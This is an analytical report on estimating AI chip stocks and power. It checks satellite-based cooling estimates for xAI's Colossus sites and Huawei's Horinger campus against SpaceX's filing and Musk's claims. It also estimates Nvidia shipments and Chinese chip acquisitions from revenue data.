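Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building full of AI chips needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Most of that equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* goes from photographs to chips in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, and count the units and their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted formulas to the specifications of hundreds of products, based on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up.
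3. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. This gives the IT power.
4. Divide the IT power by the power per chip, including each chip's share of the server and the network.

As formulas:

IT power = cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

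The second step can work very well. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually assumes that 3 gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies a capacity of 211.7 megawatts.

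But the same unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, for example how fast its fans turn. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as little as half the model's figure or as much as twice it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice when it identified the type of equipment correctly. When it mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size.

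The fourth step requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. When Epoch AI has no better information, it assumes that a new data center holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. A wrong guess can skew both the chip count and the estimated computing power. For example, 200 megawatts of IT power could run about 138,000 H100s or about 97,000 GB200s, and the GB200s would have nearly 1.8 times as much computing power in total.

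Other evidence can reveal some of these errors. Air-quality permits list the size of backup generators and gas turbines, and satellite images show substations, where power arrives from the grid. Epoch AI found six sources on power at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### Colossus 1

Musk was weeks early when he said in July 2024 that 100,000 H100s were running in Memphis. The servers alone for that many chips would need about 128 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at only 35 megawatts on 11 August, enough for about 25,000 H100s, and at 139 megawatts on 2 September.

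The filing is consistent with those dates. SpaceX says the first cluster had about 100,000 H100s, used about 130 megawatts and took 122 days to bring online. SpaceX doesn't say when the 122 days began, but counting from 24 April 2024, Epoch AI's date for the start of construction, gives 24 August.

People who doubted Musk because of the electricity supply were right about July, but the grid connection soon became a poor guide to the number of chips running, because xAI didn't wait for the grid. In February 2025, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI lists 200,000 at the site on that date. In early March, a satellite image showed that the second substation was still not quite connected. Gas turbines supplied much of the missing power. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, puts about 240 megawatts of rented turbines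 at the site.

Epoch AI estimates that the 230,000 chips in Musk's breakdown for Colossus 1 need 340 megawatts of IT power. When Anthropic leased the site in May 2026, it said the site had more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's power estimate is 13% above 300 megawatts, but Anthropic's figures are lower bounds, so they don't contradict it.

This is weaker support for the satellite method than it may seem. Epoch AI's sources for Colossus 1 include Musk's own post breaking down the GPUs, so its chip count largely repeats his. The outside evidence on power, including a disclosure by the electricity provider and a turbine permit, shows only that the site could have run that many chips. Anthropic's figures may also have come from xAI, though as a tenant Anthropic has good reason to check what it is paying for.

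Colossus 1 also shows that following cooling equipment too closely can distort an estimate of chip stocks. In September 2025, xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers, and a satellite photographed the site when some of the chillers were gone. Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then restored the old figure in November. xAI may have switched off a quarter of its computing power during the work, but the chips probably stayed in the building, so the lower figure is a poor guide to how many xAI owned.

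### The first cluster at Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a better test because SemiAnalysis published a chip count more than eight months before the filing. xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in March 2025. In an image from 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, or about 1.7 megawatts per chiller, and judged that enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and also estimated 200 megawatts.

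| | Evidence | Power | GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 119 chillers | about 200 megawatts | about 110,000 |
| SpaceX's filing, 2026 | company records | about 210 megawatts | about 110,000 |

The outside estimates were off by a factor of 1.05 for power and 1.0 for chips. This is remarkably close for an estimate that started from a photograph of a roofless row of machines, but there are reasons not to expect such accuracy every time.

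First, the two power figures measure different things. The filing's "compute power" appears to cover only the servers, because its 130 megawatts for the 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 comes to 1,300 watts each, close to the 1,275 watts per H100 in a standard server. Epoch AI reads the filing the same way. Adding 14% for the network and other machines brings the first cluster at Colossus 2 to 239 megawatts of IT power, all of which the cooling equipment has to remove as heat. The 200 megawatts of cooling that both groups saw was therefore about 16% less than the finished cluster needed. Either xAI added more cooling before it switched everything on, or the chillers could remove more heat than the estimates assumed.

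SemiAnalysis' conversion into chips made up for the shortfall. Dividing 200 megawatts by 110,000 gives 1,820 watts per GB200, which covers the server but not the rest of the IT equipment. Epoch AI allows about 2,070 watts in its entry for Colossus 1. At that rate, the estimate from the chillers would have been 97,000 GB200s, a factor error of 1.13, which would still have been very good.

SemiAnalysis may also have had information that wasn't in the photograph. It reported in the same article that xAI had already secured allocations of GPUs from Nvidia and that one of Musk's posts showed racks in place in July. From those sources, it would at least have known which chip xAI was using. If it had also heard the size of the order, it was using the chillers only to confirm a number it already had.

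The name "GB200" is also ambiguous. Nvidia uses it for a module with two GPUs, so 110,000 GB200s could mean 220,000 GPUs. The filing's power figure rules this out, because it works out to about 1,900 watts per GB200, which is what a single GPU of this type needs together with its share of the server. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs in such counts.

The filing's megawatt figures may be calculated rather than measured. The prospectus lists two SemiAnalysis publications among its sources for market and industry data, including a data sheet for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, but doesn't link either to the Colossus figures. If SpaceX multiplied its chip count by a published wattage, its power figure would agree with outside estimates made the same way. The match on chips is stronger evidence than the match on power, because SpaceX knows how many chips it bought.

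### Musk's gigawatt

In January 2026, Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI could see cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts.

The filing can settle most but not all of this dispute. After the first cluster, SpaceX brought a second online in 64 days, with 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts of server power, but the filing gives no calendar dates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the clusters to satellite images and places the first in October 2025 and the second by 6 April 2026. But if the 64 days started as soon as the first cluster was running, the second would have been online before the end of December. Colossus 2 therefore had either 239 or 490 megawatts of IT power in January, depending on whether the second cluster was running by then.

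| January 2026 | If one cluster was running (239 megawatts) | If two were running (490 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's 1,000 megawatts | 4.2 times too high | 2.0 times too high |
| Epoch AI's 350 megawatts | 1.5 times too high | 1.4 times too low |

Epoch AI's estimate was closer than Musk's claim whether one cluster was running or two. It measured cooling capacity, which has to be somewhat larger than IT power, so its error is a little smaller than the table suggests if one cluster was running and a little larger if two were. Musk might have been counting Colossus 1 as well, but that would bring the total to only 830 megawatts. He might also have meant the power supply or the planned size of the site, but in neither case would the site have had a gigawatt of working chips.

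Epoch AI did badly when it tried to predict the site's growth rather than measure its existing capacity. In November 2025 it forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 gigawatt by February 2026. Its timeline now puts the site at 239 megawatts of IT power that month and at 946 megawatts only in mid-June, so the forecast was about four months too early. Because the site quadrupled in eight months, that error made the February estimate several times too high.

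The images show that on 13 January one array of large condensers beside the building was almost complete and two more seemed to be under construction. Anyone could count them, but forecasting when they would start working was harder because that depended on deliveries, labor and turbines in another state. To judge what a site can run today, outsiders should give more weight to the equipment in the latest photograph than to any schedule, whether from the owner or a research institute.

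### Why does the filing say 1.0 gigawatt?

SpaceX also states that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provide "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", which is hard to reconcile with the clusters it describes. For Colossus 1, SpaceX mentions only the first 100,000 H100s. The table adds the other chips in Musk's breakdown, assuming the same power per chip.

| Chips | Server power (megawatts) | Source of the power figure |
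|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1: first 100,000 H100s | 130 | filing |
| Colossus 1: 50,000 more H100s and 50,000 H200s | 130 | filing's rate for the H100 |
| Colossus 1: 30,000 GB200s | 57 | filing's rate for the GB200 |
| Colossus 2: 110,000 GB200s | 210 | filing |
| Colossus 2: 110,000 GB300s | 220 | filing |
| **Total** | **747** | |
| Colossus 2, next phase: at least 220,000 GB300s | over 400 | filing |

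The total is about 250 megawatts short of a gigawatt. Adding the whole next phase would bring it to about 1,150 megawatts, which is too much. The most likely explanation is that part of the next phase was already running. SpaceX describes what this phase will add "once fully operational", which is consistent with a partial start, and another 110,000 GB300s would bring the total to 967 megawatts. Alternatively, SpaceX may have added up only the four clusters it describes, including the unfinished one, for a total of 960 megawatts. In that case, the "1.0 gigawatt" figure excludes more than half of the GPUs at Colossus 1 and includes chips that weren't yet working.

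The filing leaves out 130,000 chips at Colossus 1, so adding up only the chips it lists gives too low a total. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* does this and gets about 540,000, including planned chips. The total should be about 670,000.

SpaceX's next quarterly report gave a larger number, which Heffernan's *SpaceX* quotes as 1.4 gigawatts of "nameplate compute draw" on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. Heffernan explains the term as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by their power draw. In September, Musk put Colossus 2 at 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. If all of those were already installed in June, the two sites would come to 1,407 megawatts at the filing's rates, very close to the reported figure. The figure for the year before fits less well, since all 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 come to only 317 megawatts.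 SpaceX may have counted chips in rented data centers or some that were waiting for Colossus 2 to open.

The same company published figures of 1.0 and 1.4 gigawatts within about two months, and both may well be correct for their dates and definitions. An estimate of 1.2 gigawatts for "mid-2026" could look 20% too high against the lower figure or 15% too low against the higher one.

### Counting turbines

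SpaceX says it brought both sites online almost entirely with power generated on site. For Colossus 2, most of that power comes from a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi, where outsiders can count the turbines. xAI acknowledged 27, and later counts were 46, 59 and 69.

Turbine counts set an upper limit on the number of chips, because a site can't use more electricity than it receives. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported seven 35-megawatt turbines in operation at Southaven in September 2025. If all the later turbines were that size, 27 would generate 945 megawatts and 69 would generate 2,415. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power for June 2026 implies that Colossus 2 needs between 1,135 and 1,324 megawatts, including cooling. The 69 turbines would supply about twice that.

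That margin is too wide to support a chip count. Turbines vary in size, and an operator that can't fall back on the grid needs spares. Some turbines in a photograph may also not work yet. In early September 2025, several at Southaven were in place but not fully connected. Estimating the number of chips directly from the turbines would have overstated it at almost every stage, possibly by more than the error in Musk's gigawatt figure.

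The limit is also reliable only if the count is complete. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out turbines, had 1,140 megawatts reserved for xAI across both sites in 2025 and expected to have over 1.1 gigawatts running by the second quarter of 2027. But SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts of chips a year before that date, so an analyst who treated the Solaris figure as the most xAI could use would have been wrong. xAI must have found other turbines or drawn more from the grid.

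Rental contracts are even less helpful. According to Heffernan, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, which is more than $11 per GPU-hour. An outsider who knew only the payment and assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a common price for an H100, would have inferred 630,000 GPUs. Newer chips cost more to rent, but even at $5 the estimate would be more than twice the real number. Outsiders also don't know exactly what Anthropic's payments cover. Several reports tie the $1.25 billion a month to Colossus 1 alone, while the passage of the filing that Willison quotes refers to capacity at both sites.

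### After the filing

Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.11 million H100e. These figures match the filing closely only because Epoch AI derived them from it. The three clusters at Colossus 2 have 210, 220 and 400 megawatts of server power, or 830 in total, and multiplying by Epoch AI's standard overhead of 1.14 gives 946. The 1.11 million H100e comes from 440,000 chips at about 2.5 H100e each.

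Epoch AI looked for separate evidence that the last cluster was running. In June 2026, it calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900, both within about 10% of 946 megawatts. But the analysts already knew the figure they were checking, and the cooling model has so many adjustable assumptions that it would be easy to stop adjusting them once the results agreed. SemiAnalysis's count from September 2025 is much stronger evidence because its analysts could not have read the filing at the time.

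SpaceX's quarterly report offers a rough check on the later estimate. Epoch AI's two entries add up to 1,286 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,130 megawatts of server power. SpaceX reported 1,400 megawatts, which is 1.24 times the server power estimate. SpaceX counted installed GPUs, whereas Epoch AI tries to count those in operation, so some of the gap may be GPUs that were installed but idle.

Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 is now being tested independently of the filing. In September 2026, Musk said that another 660,000 GB300s would be working by late December "if we get lucky". They would bring Colossus 2 to 1.21 million chips, or about 3.1 million H100e. That is 1.7 times the 1.8 million H100e that Epoch AI's entry, last updated in August, projects for the first quarter of 2027. The projection is older than Musk's schedule and may not include a new building that he announced at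 the end of July. Both Musk and Epoch AI have been too optimistic about this site before.

### Sites where nobody discloses anything

xAI is unusually easy to watch. Musk posts chip counts and photographs of racks, local opponents of the turbines commission their own aerial images, and the first cooling machines at Colossus 2 were ordinary chillers standing in the open. The chip type was public knowledge before the buildings were full.

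Some American sites are already harder to count. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%. Much of the rest may be in data centers below 100 megawatts that nobody has looked for. Even an accurate count at every known site would therefore not give a national or global total.

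The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not enough on their own and that satellite images add independent verification, including for future AI agreements. Some of its data come from Epoch AI's project, to which its author contributed, so it is not an independent check on Epoch AI's numbers.

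Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, was harder to assess because Epoch AI had to infer even whether the buildings were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the campus has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in an image. Epoch AI saw these smears on Building 1's cooling towers in June 2025, and saw water vapor above the towers in March 2026. By then Building 4 also had cooling towers, but there was no vapor and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI counted Building 4 as operational only in May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

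Epoch AI's power estimate for Horinger may be about as good as those for Memphis before the filing, but converting power to chips is much less certain. Epoch AI assumes a mix of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, based on the chips' availability at the time and their efficiency. Its estimate works out to about 2,100 watts of IT power per H100e, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2. The photographs would look the same if the buildings held Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though nothing suggests that they do. With Blackwell chips, the same 170 megawatts would provide about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate.

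Epoch AI then reduces the number of chips to about 76% of what the buildings could hold, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That district also contains other companies' data centers, so Huawei's could be fuller or emptier than average. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e if every rack were in use and fall to 53,000 if half were.

If the power, the chip mix and the occupancy could each be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and the errors were independent, the overall estimate would typically be within a factor of about 1.8. If all three errors went in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 2.7. The factor for power comes from Epoch AI's experience at other sites. The factors for chip mix and occupancy are guesses, because Huawei is not known to have published the number of chips now running at Horinger. The closest thing is a report that Building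 6 will have room for 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI doesn't expect that building to open until 2028.

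## How well can Nvidia's chip shipments be worked out from its accounts?

The number of recent AI chips Nvidia has shipped can be estimated from its accounts to within roughly 15%, but the accounts are much less useful for working out who owns the chips. Nvidia's revenue includes its sales to every data center, even those that counts based on satellite images miss because nobody has found them.

### From revenue to chips

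Epoch AI's model is a division, repeated for each type of chip and each quarter:

chips shipped = compute revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Only the revenue figure comes directly from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into compute and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips), and the model uses compute revenue, minus 1 to 4% for software and cloud services. Each chip type's share of that revenue comes mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they said Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Prices come from journalists and analysts, because Nvidia seems to have stopped publishing list prices for its leading AI products after the A100.

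For the quarter to 26 October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported data-center revenue of $51.2 billion, and Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives the compute part as $43.03 billion. Using total data-center revenue instead of compute revenue would overstate the chip count by 19%. Taking 2% off the compute revenue leaves $42.2 billion for hardware. The B300 made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue that quarter. The table uses Epoch AI's price ranges and assumes, for illustration, that Hopper chips still brought in 5% of hardware revenue.

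| | B300 | B200 | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $26.7 billion | $13.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Price range | $38,000–49,000 | $33,000–42,000 | $22,000–30,000 |
| Central price | $43,200 | $37,200 | $25,600 |
| Chips | 620,000 | 360,000 | 80,000 |

The total is about 1.06 million chips, or 2.5 million H100e. It would be 930,000 chips if every price were at the top of its range and 1.2 million if every price were at the bottom. Doubling the assumed Hopper share to 10% would change the number of chips by only 3% and the computing power by 2%.

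Prices are hard to estimate partly because Nvidia sells the same chip in several forms. In one breakdown, an H100 server cost 38% more than the eight GPUs inside it, but most customers seem to buy their servers from other manufacturers. Estimates of the H100's price also varied widely. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally put the price between $25,000 and $40,000. Six months later, SemiAnalysis said Nvidia was selling the chip for $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut.

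### What Huang's totals show

The best check on the model comes from a speech Jensen Huang gave on 28 October 2025. In the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs over that generation's lifetime and 6 million Blackwells so far. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so the 6 million Blackwells are 3 million GPUs in the usual sense.

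The press often left this out. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported six million Blackwell GPUs, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns* (2025) reported 6 million "units". A reader who counted each as 2.5 H100e would have calculated 15 million H100e instead of 7.5 million.

Nvidia's revenue confirms that the smaller number, 3 million GPUs, is right. Compute revenue from February to October 2025 was $111.0 billion, and Blackwell had brought in another $11 billion in the quarter before. Even if all $122 billion had come from Blackwell, 6 million GPUs would have sold for an average of about $20,000 each, which is less than most price estimates for the older H100. With 3 million GPUs, the highest possible average is about $41,000, which fits the reported prices.

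| Shipped through October 2025, outside China | Huang | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | about 7% high |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | about 15% low |
| Both, in chips | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2% low |
| Both, in H100e | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | 7% low |

The two errors partly cancel, so the model does better on the total than on either generation.

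The Hopper estimate closely matches Huang's count but is only partly independent of it. The Decoder dates the first release of the estimates to 8 January 2026, ten weeks after Huang's speech. Later that month, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended, then raised its price assumptions in response to Huang's count. Together, the two changes left the Hopper estimate almost unchanged.

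A price that doesn't depend on Huang's count gives a better idea of the method's accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper brought in about $126 billion. At $24,000 per chip, the average price SemiAnalysis gave in 2024, that implies 5.25 million chips, 31% more than Huang's count. At $30,000, it implies 4.2 million. Both prices were reasonable at the time, so an outsider without Huang's count could easily have been off by a factor of 1.3.

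Part of the problem may be the revenue estimate, which is well above the $100 billion that Huang gave for Hopper. He may have rounded. The estimate also includes some revenue from other server parts and from the L40, a cheaper data-center chip that the model leaves out. But Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that Nvidia sold close to $20 billion worth of L40s.

The Blackwell result is better evidence because Epoch AI did not adjust its prices to close the gap. Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap, since 2.54 million GPUs contain about 5 million dies, and the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up.

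Epoch AI's assumed prices may be too high. At its central prices, its Blackwell count implies revenue of about $100 billion. If that revenue came from 3 million GPUs, the average price would be about $33,000, compared with about $39,000 in the model. The lower price is plausible if many customers bought standalone B200s or the weaker B100, because the model prices every Blackwell GPU as part of a GB200 or GB300 system. HSBC also estimated the GB200 module's price at $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU.

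The model may also have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Its 300,000 surplus Hoppers are worth around $9 billion, enough for a little over 200,000 Blackwells, which would close about half the gap. But Nvidia was fairly specific about the split between the two generations, which limits how large this error could be.

Huang was also unclear about which countries he was counting. He first said that the numbers left out "China and Asia" and then that they left out China. If he meant all of Asia, Nvidia had shipped more of both generations than he said. That would help explain the surplus of Hoppers but widen the shortfall in Blackwells.

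A forecast made before these figures were available did much worse. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a forum post, projected that Nvidia would sell 6.5 to 7 million GPUs in 2025, including 5 million Blackwells, and take in $173 billion in data-center revenue. Huang's count suggests about 3.5 million Blackwells for the year, if sales in November and December continued at the October quarter's rate, so the Blackwell forecast was about 40% too high. Revenue came in higher than projected, at around $200 billion. The error was in revenue per GPU, which the forecast implied was only about $25,000, far less than Blackwell systems brought in.

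### Can the method keep up with new products?

Estimates for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, face the same ambiguity. In his speech, Huang described one server tray as holding "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, its first quarter of production shipments. Nvidia shipped about 400,000 packages if each accounted for $50,000 of that revenue, or about 250,000 if each accounted for $80,000. Counting dies instead of packages would double either figure.

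Data-center revenue also includes a growing range of products other than GPUs. Nvidia now sells its Vera processors on their own, and NVIDIA (2026) announced full production of a separate inference chip, the Groq 3 LPX. Assigning all compute revenue to GPUs would overstate the number shipped, and the error would grow as sales of these other products rise.

### Who owns the chips?

Nvidia's accounts contain little information about individual buyers. The company reports the share of data-center revenue that comes from its largest customers as a group, and the group has changed. For the quarter to January 2025, it attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A year later it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", a group that also included Meta. The combined share of these five companies had therefore probably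 fallen over the year, from around 60%.

Nvidia has to estimate where some of its chips end up, because many go to server makers that sell them on. Companies based in Taiwan accounted for about 20% of its revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-center sales to those companies was for customers in the United States and Europe.

Outsiders therefore rely on analysts to divide the total among companies. In late 2024, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips that year, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

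According to Epoch AI, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, 1.5 times Omdia's estimate of its purchases. Meta never confirmed that it bought that many, so the plan is only a rough check on the estimate. Omdia may also have counted only part of the year, since its figure for Nvidia's total sales was well below Epoch AI's.

Omdia's figures may still be a good guide to each company's share. Epoch AI combined them with estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. The same share of the roughly 2.7 million Hoppers sold in 2024 would be about 300,000 chips, which is much closer to Meta's plan.

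Epoch AI also looked at each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024. That seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

This check doesn't work for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips. Bloomberg's analysts ranked Google above Amazon among Nvidia's customers in August 2024 and below it five months later.

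A buyer's share of the revenue also isn't quite its share of the chips, because the largest customers pay less per chip. Suppose buyers with half the market get a discount *d*. Compared with what the average price implies, each dollar they spend buys more chips by a factor of:

(1 − 0.5*d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With a discount of 5 to 10%, this adds 3 to 6% to their chip counts.

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, is one of the few owners whose chip count outsiders can check. The filing for its share sale reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. That is 1,472 watts per added GPU, within about 1% of the 1,454 watts of IT power that Epoch AI's usual method gives for an H100 or H200. The comparison assumes that CoreWeave was reporting IT power and adding only Hopper chips. If so, it supports the conversion from power to chip counts that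 estimates for other data centers depend on.

For 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity each quarter but not its GPU count. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs running at the end of the year.

### The double count

Epoch AI assigns chips to named owners and puts the rest in "Other", so a subtraction error can change the total. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other" and had therefore counted them twice. This inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or around 5%. The excess was nearly twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimated xAI had at the end of 2025.

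The correction brought the total back into line with Epoch AI's separate database of chip sales. The error was much larger relative to "Other" than to the total, so it mattered most for estimates of how many chips smaller companies hold.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it makes, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design them and oversees their production. Of Broadcom's $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, Epoch AI attributes $7 to 7.5 billion to TPUs. It estimates their prices from production costs and a profit margin of 50 to 65%. For the TPU v7, this gives about $12,000, while one research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about margins and about when Google moved to newer TPUs, which raised its estimate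 of the number of chips by only 5% but its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to estimate, because Amazon doesn't publish a quarterly revenue figure for them that outsiders could divide by a price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in those for Trainium, and the January estimate for Trainium2 was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. For the older chips that Amazon added in 2024, analysts' figures imply anything from 200,000 to 1 million. Each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even 1 million of them would provide only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own AI chips.

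## How many Nvidia chips has China acquired legally?

Chinese buyers had legally acquired about 1.9 million Nvidia AI chips by April 2025, with the combined computing power of about 440,000 H100s. Both totals are sums of counts in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which are based on Epoch AI's sales data. Nvidia is not known to have published a chip count for China, and Huang's totals for Hopper and Blackwell exclude the country.

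| Chip | Legal sales to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| **Total** | | **about 1.93 million** | **about 440,000** |

H20s make up 77% of the chips but only half of the computing power, while H800s make up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the power. The A100 count is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, whereas it made the other three for China. This uncertainty has little effect on the total, since even another 200,000 A100s would add only about 63,000 H100e.

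### How the H20 figure is calculated

The H20 estimate divides revenue by price, as Epoch AI's worldwide model does. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Applying that share to Nvidia's $102.3 billion in compute revenue for the fiscal year to January 2025 gives $13.3 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the following quarter, all from before 9 April, when the US government told the company that it needed a license. The total is almost $18 billion.

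At Epoch AI's central prices, these sums would buy 1.09 million chips in 2024 (at $12,200 each) and 0.40 million in 2025 (at $11,400 each). The total of 1.49 million is very close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1,495,352. That figure is more precise than the evidence supports, because Epoch AI's price ranges alone allow for 1.2 to 1.8 million chips, or about 190,000 to 270,000 H100e.

The analysts cited by Reuters estimated that about a million H20s brought in over $12 billion in revenue in 2024. Epoch AI's result is close to that, but the two aren't independent because Epoch AI used the same report as evidence for the price.

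Nvidia's figure for H20 sales covers only about a quarter of the $18 billion. The rest depends on the 13% share, which is based on everything Nvidia sold, including gaming cards. H20s also brought in about 13% of compute revenue in the one fiscal quarter with a disclosed figure, which supports using that share. But the license requirement stopped Nvidia from shipping another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, according to its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). With those orders, the share would have been about 19%.

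Nvidia's losses from the H20 export ban are a poor measure of how many chips China received, because they concern chips that Nvidia had not delivered. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments and projected $8 billion of lost H20 sales in the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025). Counting the charge as sales would add about 400,000 chips to an estimate of China's stock.

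### Where does Nvidia book the revenue?

Nvidia's revenue by country could help check these estimates, but it depends heavily on how the company assigns customers to countries. Nvidia used billing location until the quarter to October 2025, when it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) restates earlier years on the new basis.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from customers based in China or Hong Kong | Share of total revenue |
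|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

For fiscal 2025, the new method attributes 19% of Nvidia's revenue to China instead of 13%, a difference of about $8 billion. The methods can differ when, for example, a Chinese company has Nvidia invoice its subsidiary in Singapore, because the old method counts the sale as Singaporean and the new one counts it as Chinese. The chips may go to either country or to a third, so revenue booked in Singapore doesn't show how many chips stayed there or went on to China.

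Replacing 13% with 19% in the H20 calculation would raise the total from 1.5 to 2.0 million chips, a bigger change than the uncertainty about prices. But the higher share probably includes many chips that never entered China. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. A Chinese server maker such as Lenovo can sell its servers abroad, and a Chinese internet company can install chips in Malaysia.

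The headquarters figure can greatly overstate how many chips China acquired, so it is useful only as an upper limit. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia could sell H20s freely for only about the first ten weeks, yet it took in $19.7 billion from customers headquartered in China. Dividing that sum by the H20's price would give 1.7 million chips, about four times the number implied by the $4.6 billion of reported H20 sales. The billing figure is also imperfect, but Nvidia told investors that the H20 had no market outside China, so at least the H20 revenue is unlikely to include many chips for other countries.

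The A800 and H800 counts can be checked only against the upper limit. At Epoch AI's central prices, the two counts imply sales of about $4.9 billion, well below the $12.3 billion limit for fiscal 2024. Sales of twice as many chips would also fall below that limit.

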